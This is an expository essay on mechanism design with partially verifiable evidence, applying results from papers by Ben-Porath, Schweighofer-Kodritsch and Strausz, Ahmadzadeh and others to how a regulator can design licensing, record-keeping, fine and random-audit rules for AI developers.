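If eᵢ counts as the honest file of type i, then type 3 can pose as type 1, and type 1 can pose as type 2, but type 3 can't pose as type 2. The relation therefore isn't nested. Normality still holds, because presenting e₂ proves everything that type 1 can prove. Nesting fails only because all four types can present e₁, the item assigned to type 1. A regulator can fix this by asking each firm to state its type and attach the strongest item that type holds, which for type 1 is e₂.

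Ben-Porath and colleagues report that under normality this format loses nothing. A plan is then implementable if and only if it meets two conditions. First, no type gains by claiming to be another type whose strongest item it can present. Second, for any weaker item a firm might present instead, the regulator has a response that no type able to present that item prefers to what the plan already gives it. Such a response exists if the weakest-evidence-type condition holds or if some outcome is bad for everyone, as the next section explains.

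### Searching for the best rule

A regulator that can't achieve its ideal plan wants to find the rule that leads to the fewest serious mistakes. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* shows that how hard that rule is to find depends heavily on whether the relation is transitive.

Without transitivity, finding the best rule is NP-hard even if there are only two outcomes and every firm prefers the same one. The proof uses three groups of developers. The regulator strongly wants to approve the good ones and would like to restrict the bad ones. It doesn't care how it treats the third group, which is included only because others can copy its files. Each good developer can send its own file or copy either of two files from the third group. Each bad developer can copy the honest file of any good developer or one of a few files from the third group.

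If the regulator approves even one good developer's honest file, every bad developer gets in. For each good developer, it should instead approve one of the two files that developer can copy, though this also lets in any bad developer who can copy the same file. With 50 good developers there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. Finding the combination that lets in the fewest bad developers is the same problem as MinSAT, an NP-hard problem of setting variables to true or false so that as few of the given conditions as possible hold.

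This is a worst-case result, and a regulator with three licence classes and a dozen kinds of developer could try every rule. But the result suggests that no one will find a general method for reading files that firms have edited strategically.

If the relation is transitive and firms agree on which outcomes are better, the regulator can consider only honest rules, which need only give each firm an outcome at least as good as that of every firm it can pose as. The paper turns the search for the best such rule into the problem of splitting a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight, which computers solve quickly. With 1,000 types and five outcomes, the network has 5,002 nodes and about five million links. The same algorithm runs when the relation isn't transitive, but it then finds only the best honest rule, and some rule that lets firms misreport may be better.

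### Cut-offs when firms can hide but not forge

In *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) find an especially simple best rule for a case where evidence can only understate the truth. In their example, a technology firm's hiring committee prefers sociable candidates to good programmers. The committee can hide a candidate's coding certificates but can't make up new ones.

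In their setup, someone must choose one of several projects, and an agent knows how good each project is for both of them. Suppose a regulator must choose between two release plans for a new model. The developer knows the public benefit of each plan and how much it would like each one. It can withhold evidence of a plan's benefit but can't exaggerate the benefit, and it can say whatever it likes about its own preferences. The resulting relation is nested, so the regulator needs to consider only honest rules.

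Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that all honest rules have the same form. The evidence determines which plans are available, and the developer gets its favourite among them. More evidence of benefit can make more plans available but can never remove one.

With two plans, the rule that maximises the expected public benefit always makes one plan available, and makes the other available if its proven benefit reaches a cut-off. When the developer's preferences are independent of the public benefit, the cut-off is the average benefit of a plan.

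Say the benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the cut-off is ½. Half the time the optional plan falls short, and the public gets the default plan, which is worth ½ on average. The other half of the time the developer picks its favourite. That is equally likely to be the optional plan, now worth ¾ on average, or the default, worth ½. The public therefore gets

½ × ½ + ½ × (½ × ¾ + ½ × ½) = 0.5625

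on average. If the developer could claim anything, no rule would do better than 0.5, and a regulator that could see the benefits for itself would get 0.667. Evidence that firms can hide but not forge thus delivers three eighths of the possible improvement.

The cut-off for the optional plan ignores the default plan's benefit so that developers have no reason to hide evidence of that benefit. If the optional plan were available only when it beat the default, evidence in favour of the default would rule out the optional plan, and a developer that preferred the optional plan would hide that evidence.

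The cut-off falls as the developer's interests come closer to the public's, at least when both kinds of payoff follow a normal distribution. A regulator should therefore give more freedom to a developer that wants roughly what the public wants. If the regulator cares only about the chance of picking the better project, and the payoffs are independent, the best cut-off is the median benefit instead of the average. Goel and Hann-Caruthers conjecture that cut-offs are also best with three or more projects.

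### Signatures, sequence numbers and hash chains

Regulators can change which firms can pose as which others, because several common techniques make particular kinds of tampering visible.

A *digital signature* is a code that a laboratory computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. If the laboratory signs its evaluation reports, a developer can't invent a report or change a number in a real one, but it can still omit reports. It can also pass off a report on a safer model as a report on this one, unless the signed text identifies the exact model. If the developer signs its own logs with its own key, the signature doesn't stop it from forging them.

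*Sequence numbers* help the regulator detect omitted reports. The laboratory numbers its reports on each developer 1, 2, 3 and so on, and includes the number in the signed text. A developer that files reports 1, 2 and 4 reveals that it is holding back report 3. But if it files 1, 2 and 3 and holds back the fourth, there is no gap, so the regulator also has to ask the laboratory for the latest number.

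A *hash-chained log* protects records that a developer keeps itself. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes, deletes or inserts an entry in the middle, the fingerprint stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it.

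Fingerprints aren't enough by themselves, because a developer that controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it. So the developer has to deposit the latest fingerprint with someone else, such as the regulator, at regular intervals. If it does so every midnight, it can still rewrite today's entries undetected, but not yesterday's. The developer can also keep an entry's content confidential by showing only its fingerprint, and the regulator will at least know that an entry has been withheld.

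Protection against only one kind of tampering can make a regulator worse off. In the earlier example of three developers that could each make one edit, the regulator could plan to approve either both developers that passed the evaluation or only the one that also had no incident.

| Protection | Approve {a} and {a, b} | Approve only {a} |
|---|---|---|
| None | works, if the regulator approves only the file {a} | fails |
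| Against forgery only | works with honest files | fails |
| Against deletion only | fails | works |
| Against both | works with honest files | works |

Protection against forgery improves the first plan, because the developer with an incident no longer has to hide it. Protecting only against deletion makes that plan fail. The developer holding {a, b} can now send only its honest file, so the regulator has to approve {a, b}, and the developer holding {b} forges an evaluation and sends the same file. Protection against deletion is what matters for the second plan, because the regulator needs to see who had an incident. A regulator choosing between these techniques should first decide which developers it wants to tell apart.

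Even a log with both protections shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the developer wrote them. If an engineer records a failed test as a pass, the chain preserves the false entry, and a signature shows who vouched for it but not whether it is true. If the developer turns logging off before a dangerous test, the test never receives an entry number, so the log has no gap in its numbering and looks exactly like that of a developer that never ran the test.

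These techniques stop firms with different logs from imitating one another, but firms with different histories can still have the same log. To tell them apart, the regulator needs a record that the firm didn't write, such as a cloud provider's bill for computing time that the firm's log omits.

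## When the regulator can dictate which document is shown

A regulator can sometimes achieve more if it decides for itself which of a developer's documents it is shown. Even a log that nobody can alter is no use to a regulator that never receives it.

Usually the developer chooses which document to send, so the regulator has to attach an outcome to every document that might arrive, including ones it would rather not receive. A regulator with *control over evidence* can instead offer each licence on condition that the developer presents one specified document. If the developer takes the licence and sends anything else, a court penalises it. Auction rules fix the winner's payment in much the same way, and the winner can't decide afterwards to pay less.

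With or without control, the regulator sees which item the developer presents and can base its decision on it. Without control, however, it faces *moral hazard*, meaning that the developer chooses what to present and the regulator can influence that choice only through its consequences. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz point out that earlier versions of the revelation principle for evidence all assumed a regulator without control.

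### The conditions with and without control

Leaving lotteries aside, the condition with control is the one from the first section, in which the regulator assigns each type t an item e(t) that t holds:

u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) whenever e(t′) is in E(t).

The firm compares only the items that the regulator has assigned to somebody, because the menu contains no others.

Without control, the regulator needs a rule g that specifies an outcome g(r, e) for every type r that a firm might claim to be and every item e that it might present. An honest firm of type t must hold some item e(t) that gets it the planned outcome, so that g(t, e(t)) = f(t). It must also be unable to do better with any other combination:

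u(f(t), t) ≥ u(g(r, e), t) for every claim r and every item e in E(t).

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that a plan can be implemented without control if and only if some rule meets these requirements. In the general version of their theorem, the regulator hears the claim and then recommends an item. With a single firm and no lotteries, the recommendation is redundant because the firm can work it out from the rule.

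This inequality covers everything the firm holds, and it's easier to understand in two parts. For items that the regulator has assigned to some type, it amounts to the condition for a regulator with control. For every other item e, the regulator needs a response xₑ that tempts nobody:

u(f(t), t) ≥ u(xₑ, t) for every type t that can present e.

The only effect of control is that the regulator no longer has to find these responses. Control therefore never hurts, and it helps only by ruling out some items. The paper states as a corollary that a plan works with control exactly when there is a set of items, including at least one that each type holds, such that the plan would work without control if those were the only items.

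To see why, suppose a plan works with control, and delete every item that the regulator did not assign. Every type still has its own item, and the regulator no longer needs a response to unassigned items. Conversely, suppose the plan works without control once some items are deleted. A regulator with control can then look at which item each type would present and which outcome it would get, and offer exactly those pairs as its menu.

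### Two risks and an empty file

Suppose one developer's logs show that its model can break into computer networks, and another's show that its model can help design a pathogen. The regulator can impose a cyber restriction, which withholds the model's network tools from ordinary customers, or a biological restriction, which withholds detailed answers about laboratory work. The cyber developer sells mainly to programmers and the biology developer mainly to drug companies. Each therefore prefers the restriction aimed at the other's risk, which it values at 1, to the restriction aimed at its own risk, which it values at 0. Either developer can also hand in an empty file.

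The regulator wants each developer to get the restriction that matches its own risk, but each developer prefers the other's restriction. If the regulator responds to an empty file with the cyber restriction, the biology developer will hide its log to get that restriction. If the regulator responds with the biological restriction, the cyber developer will hide its log instead. Requiring a declaration as well doesn't help, because either developer can attach any declaration to an empty file. Choosing the restriction at random doesn't help either, because each developer would have some chance of getting the restriction it prefers by hiding its log, and no chance by showing it.

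When the regulator controls which document is shown, it can offer the cyber restriction to any developer that presents a cyber log and the biological restriction to any developer that presents a biological log. The cyber developer would prefer the biological restriction, but it has no biological log, so it takes the cyber restriction. The same reasoning applies to the biology developer, with the roles reversed. Neither developer can file nothing, because every option the regulator offers requires a log.

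Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz use this example, applied here to AI, to show that control can be valuable. With two developers and two restrictions, there are only four plans.

| Plan | Declarations only | Documents, without control | Documents, with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber restriction for both | works | works | works |
| Biological restriction for both | works | works | works |
| Each gets the restriction aimed at the other's risk | works | works | works |
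| Each gets the restriction aimed at its own risk | fails | fails | works |

In this example, a regulator that collects documents but lets developers choose which ones to submit achieves no more than one that collects declarations. In many other economic problems, someone who can observe an action loses nothing by publishing a schedule of what will follow each choice. Here, a schedule that lists an outcome for every possible file achieves less than a set of licence conditions.

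Control depends on the penalty for breaking those conditions. The cyber developer could apply for the biological restriction, fail to produce a biological log, and hope to keep the restriction anyway. The theorem assumes that doing this leaves a developer worse off than any of the regulator's outcomes would, which here means a payoff below 0. If the developer kept the restriction and only paid a fine, the fine would have to cost it at least 1, its entire gain.

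A regulator that can dictate which document is shown can also keep certain developers out of a voluntary scheme, such as a government testing programme that gives its members some advantage. It can demand a document that those developers lack, and they will stay away because joining would put them in breach. Without this control, the regulator has to give every developer that applies some place in the scheme, and if every place is better than staying out, all of them will apply.

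### Honest firms with nothing to show

If there is also a start-up that has no logs and can submit only an empty file, the regulator gains nothing from being able to dictate which document is shown.

The start-up has to get one of the two restrictions. It has only an empty file to present, so if the regulator gives it the cyber restriction, the menu must offer that restriction for an empty file, and the biology developer will take the offer. If the regulator gives the start-up the biological restriction instead, the cyber developer will take that. Before the start-up arrived, the plan worked if the regulator could dictate which document was shown. Now it fails with or without that control.

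The start-up makes the example satisfy the *weakest-evidence-type condition*. For every item e, there must be some type w such that

E(w) ⊆ E(t) whenever e is in E(t).

Anyone who can present e can then also present everything that w holds. In the original example, the empty file violated the condition because both developers could send it, but each had a log that the other lacked, and there was no third developer whose evidence both could match. With the start-up included, the empty file meets the condition. The start-up has nothing else to send, so anyone who can send an empty file can match its evidence.

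Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that control is worthless whenever this condition holds. Suppose a plan works with control, and the regulator has assigned item e to nobody. A regulator without control can respond to e with f(w), the outcome planned for w, the weakest type that can present e. Any type t that can present e can also present e(w), the item assigned to w. So t could already have chosen f(w) from the menu but preferred its own outcome, and offering f(w) for e gives t nothing new. The regulator can do this for every unassigned item, so it never needed to refuse any.

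A document that only one type of developer can present always passes the test, because that type is also the weakest type that can present it. A document can fail only if several types can present it, as with an empty file, a standard safety policy, or a summary that every developer publishes. If developers can omit anything but forge nothing, the condition holds when every partial file is the complete honest file of some developer.

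It can also hold when every developer's honest file contains at least one document. Suppose one developer has only a passed evaluation and another has the evaluation and an incident record. The regulator can treat an empty file as though it came from the first developer. Both developers have the evaluation, so either could get that treatment anyway by filing the evaluation alone.

Many applied models satisfy the weakest-evidence-type condition by construction. One is the model Dye introduced in 1985, which Ben-Porath and colleagues describe as the most widely used departure from the assumption that firms can prove everything. In it, some firms can prove their type and others can prove nothing, and for each firm with proof there is another with the same private information and no proof. An empty file could therefore always come from a firm that has nothing else, so whoever uses this model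 can ignore who controls which document is shown. Green and Laffont's nested range condition also implies the weakest-evidence-type condition. Normality doesn't, since the cyber and biology developers each have one file that proves everything they could prove, and control still matters.

The condition is also necessary, in a limited sense. If it fails for the evidence that firms hold, control has value under some preferences, though perhaps not the ones firms really have. The proof generalises the two-developer example. When an item has no weakest type behind it, there is a group of types that all hold the item, such that every type in the population has something that at least one group member lacks.

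Suppose each member of the group has a different favourite outcome, except that types with the same evidence share one, and everyone outside the group is indifferent. Suppose also that the plan denies every member its favourite. With control over which document is shown, the regulator can offer each favourite only in return for items that the members who want it don't have, and every type can still take something from the menu. Without control, the regulator has to assign some outcome to the shared item. Whichever outcome it picks is some member's favourite, and that member will present the item to get it.

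### Making the empty file unattractive

A regulator that can't dictate which document is shown can still deter developers from sending an empty file if it can respond with an outcome they dislike enough. Suppose again that there is no start-up, and that the regulator can suspend a model, which both developers value at −1. It announces that an empty file leads to suspension, a cyber log to the cyber restriction and a biological log to the biological restriction. Each developer then sends its log and gets 0, and the regulator never has to suspend a model.

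Suspension is a *common worst outcome*, an outcome x* for which

u(x, t) ≥ u(x*, t) for every outcome x and every type t.

If one outcome, x*, is the worst for every firm, control doesn't help the regulator, whatever evidence firms hold. The regulator can take the menu it would use with control and attach x* to every item that isn't on it. No firm gains by presenting those items, since any outcome the menu gives it is at least as good. Control deters firms through a court that punishes breaches of the licence conditions, but here the regulator can deter them itself by assigning x*.

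A common worst outcome always exists if there are finitely many outcomes and all firms rank them in the same order. For example, when every developer wants approval and the only alternative is refusal, refusal is the worst outcome for all of them, and a regulator can refuse anyone who files the wrong item. A regulator that can charge any amount of money can also create a common worst outcome. According to Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, economists have given little attention to control over actions that a court can observe because a large enough payment deters any such action.

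If no outcome is worst for every type, control over which document is shown has value for some pattern of evidence. In one such pattern, each type has a document for each of its worst outcomes, and every type can also submit an empty file. The regulator's plan is to give every type one of its worst outcomes. With control, the regulator offers each outcome only in return for the matching document, so a firm can choose only among its worst outcomes. Without control, some type prefers the outcome that follows an empty file to its worst outcomes, so firms of that type will file nothing.

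Restrictions aimed at dangerous capabilities can easily give every firm the outcome it likes least. A developer with strong cyber capabilities may also make most of its money from them, so the restriction that fits its risk is the one that costs it the most revenue.

A regulator can do without a common worst outcome if its response to each unwanted file leaves the firms able to send that file no better off than the plan does. For example, it could impose both restrictions on a developer that files nothing. If the cyber developer loses nothing from the biological restriction, the two together leave it with 0, the same as honesty, and the same goes for the biology developer. A small fine would break the tie. This solves the original problem without a severe sanction, so the example depends on the regulator having to choose one restriction. It might have to if the law allows each restriction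 only when the regulator has evidence of the corresponding risk.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz keep the two conditions and add that many settings satisfy them naturally. Their claim is plausible for a regulator that decides only whether to approve a model, but less obvious for one that chooses among several restrictions and has limited powers to punish.

### Capped fines and uneven sanctions

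Suppose each restriction costs its target $10 million and the other developer nothing, and the regulator can't impose both. If the file is empty, it imposes the biological restriction and a fine. The biology developer has no reason to hide its log, but the cyber developer would save $10 million by hiding its own, so the fine must be at least $10 million to deter it. If the law caps fines at $6 million, the cyber developer hides its log, pays the fine and still saves $4 million.

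Giving the regulator control wouldn't help if the same capped fine were the only penalty for breaking the licence conditions. The cyber developer would apply for the biological restriction, fail to show the required log, pay $6 million and again be $4 million ahead. Both control and a common worst outcome rely on a large enough penalty, which a low cap can rule out.

The regulator may be able to deter hiding with a smaller fine. When the file is empty, it could impose the cyber restriction for half the year and the biological restriction for the other half. If costs are proportional to time, hiding the log then saves either developer only $5 million, so a $5 million fine is enough to deter it, and that is within the $6 million cap.

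A flat cap also treats developers of different sizes unequally. If the matching restriction would cost a small developer $10 million and a large one $50 million, a $20 million cap would let the regulator deter the small developer but not the large one. A cap that rises with revenue may track the gain from hiding a log more closely, but only if revenue is a reasonable guide to what the restriction would cost. Revenue is a poor guide for a developer that earns little now but expects to earn a great deal next year.

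Ben-Porath and colleagues discuss a rule that fines someone for failing to produce a requested document, and they call large fines unnatural in many settings, even if nobody would ever pay them in equilibrium. Regulators also make mistakes, which the model leaves out. A developer whose log was lost in a server failure would face the same penalty as one that hid it, and such accidents matter more when the penalty is larger.

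Sanctions other than fines hurt some firms much more than others. Suppose a suspension would cost the cyber developer $100 million but the biology developer only $2 million, because the biology developer plans to retire its model next month. The biological restriction would cost the biology developer $10 million, because it would also apply to the next model. If an empty file leads to suspension, the biology developer will file one to avoid the restriction.

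The regulator can't solve this by tailoring the sanction to the developer, because it receives the same empty file from both. If the sanction depends on who the developer claims to be, each developer will claim whatever brings the milder one. The sanction therefore has to be severe enough to deter the firm that minds it least. Here the regulator could add a fine of at least $8 million to the suspension, which would raise the biology developer's loss to at least the $10 million it would lose by being honest.

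A developer that has already published its model weights may mind suspension even less, since its users can keep running their copies. Some threats, such as suspending a model that hospitals rely on, would hurt the public as much as the firm. The results above assume that the regulator would carry out the threat, but a later section drops this assumption.

### What a record-keeping duty changes

Sanctions for empty files become harder to justify when some developers really have no records. Suppose that out of 100 developers, 40 have cyber logs, 40 have biological logs, and 20 have no logs. Of those 20, 10 have cyber risks and 10 have biological risks. The regulator can impose a cyber restriction, impose a biological restriction, or suspend the model.

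If the regulator suspends every developer that files nothing, the 80 with logs will file them and get the right restriction, but the 20 without logs will have their models suspended through no fault of their own. If it instead applies the cyber restriction to developers that file nothing, all 40 developers with biological logs will hide them and get the wrong restriction, as will the 10 developers without logs whose risk is biological. The regulator has to choose between 20 suspensions and 50 wrong restrictions, and should prefer the suspensions only if one suspension does less than 2.5 times as much harm as one wrong restriction. The power to dictate which document is shown doesn't improve either option, because the developers without logs make the weakest-evidence-type condition hold.

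A law that required every developer to keep logs would change this. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz take the evidence that firms hold as given, so this argument is an inference from their results. If everyone complies, no honest developer has an empty file. The weakest-evidence-type condition then fails, and the power to refuse empty files becomes valuable because nobody needs to send one.

The table shows when the regulator can give each developer, cyber or biology, the restriction that fits, assuming it can impose only one restriction and has no other way to penalize an empty file.

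| | Regulator must decide on every file | Regulator can refuse empty files |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers honestly have no logs | fails | fails |
| Every developer has logs | fails | works |

In this example, neither power achieves anything by itself. If a legislature requires logs but makes the regulator decide on whatever arrives, developers will keep good logs and withhold them. If it lets the regulator refuse empty files but doesn't require logs, the regulator can't use that power without shutting out honest firms. A common worst outcome can replace the power to refuse, so the duty to keep logs also makes harsh sanctions for empty files more useful.

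The argument is more complicated if some developers break the law and keep no logs. The model still treats them as types that can send only an empty file, so the weakest-evidence-type condition still holds and control is formally worthless. But the regulator now has much less reason to be lenient with them. If it is willing to suspend a developer that illegally kept no records, its plan can include suspension for an empty file, and the other developers will then file their logs. The duty to keep logs works partly by creating evidence and partly by making the regulator more willing to penalize a firm that has none.

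Developers also decide what to record, and may do so with the regulator's rule in mind. When an empty file leads to a mild outcome, the cyber developer gains as much by never creating the log as by hiding it. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz expect their conclusions about control to carry over to models in which firms acquire their evidence, such as Ben-Porath and colleagues' model of an agent who searches for something to show, but they don't prove it. A record-keeping duty would be a natural case to test.

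The duty must also cover the documents that distinguish one developer from another. Suppose the law requires only a two-page summary of testing, and the cyber and biological results appear only in the detailed logs. Every developer will have a summary, but some may honestly have nothing more. Submitting only the summary then works the same way as submitting an empty file, because the regulator can't refuse it without shutting out developers that have complied with the law.

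Exemptions can undo the duty in the same way. If small developers needn't keep logs and may file nothing, a large developer can hide its logs and claim to be small. The regulator can prevent this by asking small developers to prove their size. A bill from a cloud provider wouldn't be enough, because a large developer could show one small bill and omit the others. A tax authority's certificate that total revenue fell below the threshold would be better, as long as a large developer can't obtain one through a subsidiary. Small developers then have a document to file, so the regulator can still refuse empty files.

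## Random audits, penalties and lotteries

A regulator can let developers file reports without documents and then inspect some of the developers at random. Most developers get whatever their report entitles them to, but none knows beforehand whether it will have to open its records.

Let g be what a developer gains from a false report that nobody discovers. Suppose an inspection cancels that gain and brings a fine of F. If the regulator inspects each report with probability p, the lie is worth

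(1 − p)g − pF

on average. Honesty is worth 0 on the same scale, so the developer has no reason to lie if

p ≥ g/(g + F).

When the gain is €50 million and the fine is €15 million, the regulator has to inspect about 77% of reports, which saves little over inspecting them all. A fine of €600 million lowers the share to about 7.7%. To inspect only 1%, the regulator would need a fine of €4.95 billion, or 99 times the gain.

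### When inspections fall short

The formula assumes that an inspection always uncovers a lie. If inspectors find only 70% of lies, the regulator has to inspect about 11% of reports under the €600 million fine. Under the €15 million fine, no inspection rate is high enough to deter lying. Even if the regulator inspected every report, a lie would bring in €15 million on average, while the average fine would be €10.5 million.

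The developer must also be able to pay. A company with only €10 million left to lose effectively faces a fine of €10 million, even if the statute sets a higher one, so the regulator has to inspect it with probability 83%. The inspection must also come early enough to cancel the gain. If the developer has already used the false report to win customers and keeps what it earned, p has to be at least g/F, which is 8.3% with the larger fine. With the €10 million fine, no inspection rate is high enough.

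The records must still exist when the inspector arrives. Suppose missing logs bring a fine of €1 million, and the regulator can't prove a report false without them. A developer that has lied will delete its logs and come out €49 million ahead even if the regulator inspects it every time, so the penalty for missing records matters more than the penalty for lying.

Inspectors may also be unwilling to report what they find. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. A randomly selected group of plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors went back to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors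 tended to report readings just below the legal limit when true pollution was higher. Auditors under the new one reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The inspection formula also gives the chance of a repeat visit needed to keep auditors honest. Suppose an auditor earns €20,000 by passing a bad plant and would lose €180,000 of future work if caught. It stays honest if the chance of a repeat visit is at least 10%.

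The experiment is good evidence that an inspection uncovers more when the inspected firm doesn't choose and pay the inspector. Because it changed several things at once, it doesn't show which mattered most. It also studied the honesty of auditors, and didn't test whether occasional inspections keep firms' own reports honest. Pollution is relatively easy to check because someone can measure the same chimney again, but an inspector checking whether a developer ran a dangerous test last year may have only the developer's records.

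### Which reports to check

The formula gives the lowest inspection rate that deters one particular lie. A regulator that must pay for inspections must also decide which reports to inspect and how to treat firms afterwards. Economists call this problem *costly state verification*. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) traces it to Townsend's 1979 model, in which an entrepreneur borrows from an investor, privately sees how much the project earned, and reports a figure. The investor can pay to check the figure.

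The best contract resembles ordinary debt. Suppose the repayment is 40. An entrepreneur who reports earnings of 40 or more repays 40, and the investor doesn't check. If the entrepreneur reports less, the investor checks and takes all the earnings. The repayment has to be the same for all unchecked reports, because otherwise the entrepreneur would choose the one with the lowest repayment. A regulator could copy this by giving the same standard treatment to every developer it doesn't inspect, and inspecting any developer that claims to deserve better.

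In Townsend's model, a check either happens for certain or doesn't happen. In 1987, Border and Sobel allowed random checks and limited what the parties pay before and after a check. According to Ahmadzadeh, they showed that the chance of a check may fall as the entrepreneur's wealth rises, and they gave examples in which the best contract combines rare checks with large rewards.

The debt example suggests why rewards help. An entrepreneur who earned exactly 40 and repays it all has nothing left. Claiming to have earned nothing can't leave the entrepreneur worse off, since the investor can take at most the same 40. The entrepreneur will therefore lie unless a check is certain. Random checks can work only if honest entrepreneurs keep something that they would lose if caught lying.

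### Rewards for passing an inspection

In Ahmadzadeh's own model, a regulator sets a pollution limit, a, for a firm. The firm's type, θ, is the strictest limit it would accept before closing down or moving away, so clean firms have a low θ. The payoffs are

firm: (a − θ + 1)^α − 1  
regulator: v₀(θ) − (a − θ)^β,

with α between 0 and 1 and β above 1. The firm likes a looser limit, though each further loosening helps it less, while the damage that concerns the regulator grows faster and faster. The regulator would like to set a equal to θ, but it doesn't know θ unless it pays φ for an inspection, which reveals θ perfectly. There are no fines. A firm can always refuse the limit and leave, in which case both sides get 0, so the worst that can happen to a liar is losing its place in the market.

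If the regulator can commit to everything in advance, the best rule divides firms into up to three groups. The regulator gives the cleanest firms a common limit and never inspects them. It inspects firms in the middle with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. It offers the dirtiest firms a limit they won't accept. The regulator almost never inspects a firm for certain, because inspecting slightly less often saves money, and in the few cases it doesn't inspect, it can set a limit that hardly tempts anyone to lie.

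A firm in the middle group gets a looser limit if the regulator inspects it and finds its report true than if the regulator doesn't inspect it. Suppose the chance of inspection is one half, and the limit is worth 2 to an honest firm whether or not it is inspected. A lying firm that values the limit equally gets 2 if it isn't inspected and 0 if it is, or 1 on average. If the limit is instead worth 1 without an inspection and 3 after one, the honest firm still gets 2 on average, but the lying firm gets only ½.

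To offer this reward, the regulator has to promise a limit that it will know is too loose. Ahmadzadeh considers it unrealistic to assume that institutions can commit this fully, and examines what happens when the regulator can commit to its limits or to its inspections but not to both. In either case, the regulator no longer gains from inspecting at random.

A regulator that can commit only to limits does as well as one that can commit to everything but must inspect each type either always or never. It picks a cut-off c, gives every firm below c the limit c without inspection, inspects firms above c, and sets each one's limit equal to its θ. It excludes the dirtiest firms if they are worth less than the inspection cost φ. Raising c slightly saves φ on each firm the regulator no longer inspects, but loosens the limit for every firm below c. If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β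 = 2, these effects balance where c² = φ. The regulator then leaves the cleanest 30% of firms uninspected when φ = 0.09 and the cleanest half when φ = 0.25, as long as the firms just above the cut-off are worth inspecting.

This regulator can't commit to inspecting, so it needs a reason to inspect when a firm asks. It can create one by committing to an impossibly strict limit for any firm that asks for an inspection and doesn't get one. If the regulator skipped the inspection to save its cost φ, the firm would leave, and the regulator would lose more than φ.

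A regulator that can commit only to inspections does no better than this, and may do worse. The dirtiest firms are in the uninspected group, and the regulator will be tempted to loosen the limit to keep some of them. To remove the temptation, it has to inspect some firms that aren't worth the cost of inspecting. When the rule excludes nobody, this problem disappears, and the two kinds of commitment lead to the same outcome. The regulator then only has to promise an inspection to any firm that asks for one.

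Ahmadzadeh gives an example of each kind of regulator. American law fixes clean-air standards, but the Environmental Protection Agency's budget changes from year to year, so it can't credibly promise to audit a fixed share of firms. In the first phase of the European carbon market (2005 to 2007), the law required accredited auditors to verify emissions, but governments gave in to industry and handed out too many allowances. The model suggests that an AI regulator in the American agency's position should fix which claims trigger an inspection rather than rely on an announced audit rate.

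### How few scores need checking

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies students who report their own marks for a home exam. The teacher can call some of them in to find out what they really know. The same model fits developers that score their own safety and get more lenient treatment for higher scores. Each student has a true score t between 0 and 1 and wants the highest possible grade. The teacher's rule must make honesty the best choice whatever others do, must never grade an honest student below t, and can't give any grade below −ξ. Within these limits, the teacher wants to check few students and avoid overly generous grades.

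The best rules all have a cut-off γ. Anyone who reports γ or less gets γ without a check. Anyone who reports a higher score t gets t, unless a check shows the report to be false, in which case the grade is −ξ. The probability of a check is

(t − γ)/(t + ξ).

The inspection formula also applies here. A liar gives up a grade of γ that it could have received without lying, so the gain from the lie is t − γ and the effective fine is γ + ξ.

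Meir and colleagues prove that for any rule meeting the three requirements, some cut-off rule checks no more students and is no more generous, however the true scores are distributed. Let γ be the most a liar can get under the original rule. Honest students must get at least γ too, or they would lie. An unchecked student who reports t must get at least t, in case the report is true, so a liar who reports t and faces a check with probability q gets at least (1 − q)t − qξ. That amount can't exceed γ, so q is at least (t − γ)/(t + ξ).

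If true scores are spread evenly, γ is ½ and the lowest possible grade is 0, the teacher checks about 15% of students, and grades are on average 0.125 higher than deserved. If the teacher can go down to −1, the share of students checked falls to about 7% and the average excess stays the same. The paper also uses real distributions, such as SAT scores, for which a teacher who can't give negative grades could keep the average excess below 5% while checking only 20% of students.

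If no grade can be negative and some students deserve 0, grading everyone correctly requires checking everyone. A student who deserves 0 has nothing to lose by lying, just like the entrepreneur who has to hand over everything. A regulator that can only refuse approval has the same problem with developers it would refuse even if they told the truth. It can treat them leniently and withdraw that leniency if they lie, find a penalty worse than refusal, or inspect every developer that asks for more.

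In an example based on American tax data, a grade of 1 means paying no tax. Nobody honest has a grade near 0, so everyone has something to lose. If γ = 0.6 and cheaters lose their whole income, the authority charges everyone the right amount by auditing 30% of people. If it caps the tax rate at 25%, it audits only 14.6% of people, and the average undercharge is only 0.3% of income.

To choose the γ that meets a target for generosity, the teacher must know how scores are distributed. A teacher who doesn't know this can instead set each student's cut-off from the other students' reports. This requires no further checks and adds at most 1/n to the average excess, where n is the number of students. That increase is negligible for a thousand students, but for ten AI developers the bound is 0.1, a tenth of the whole scale.

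Imperfect checks make the problem much harder, because an honest student may have a bad day. One rule that still works checks a report of t with probability t. It gives t + ¼ without a check and 2s − ¾ after one, where s is the score the check produces. A student with true score t who reports x expects

¼ + 2tx − x²,

which is highest when x = t. But the teacher now checks half the students if scores are spread evenly, and some grades may be as low as −¾. If grades can't be negative, Meir and colleagues conjecture that nothing beats a simple mixture of checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

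### Asking for a document at random

In the inspections described so far, the regulator sees everything. A regulator that can look at only one document can still choose it at random, without telling the developer in advance which one it will be.

Suppose one developer has a signed cyber evaluation, another has a signed biology evaluation, and a third has both. Each can also submit an empty file. The regulator wants to approve only the third and restrict the others. It can't do this by asking for one particular document, because at least one of the other two also has it.

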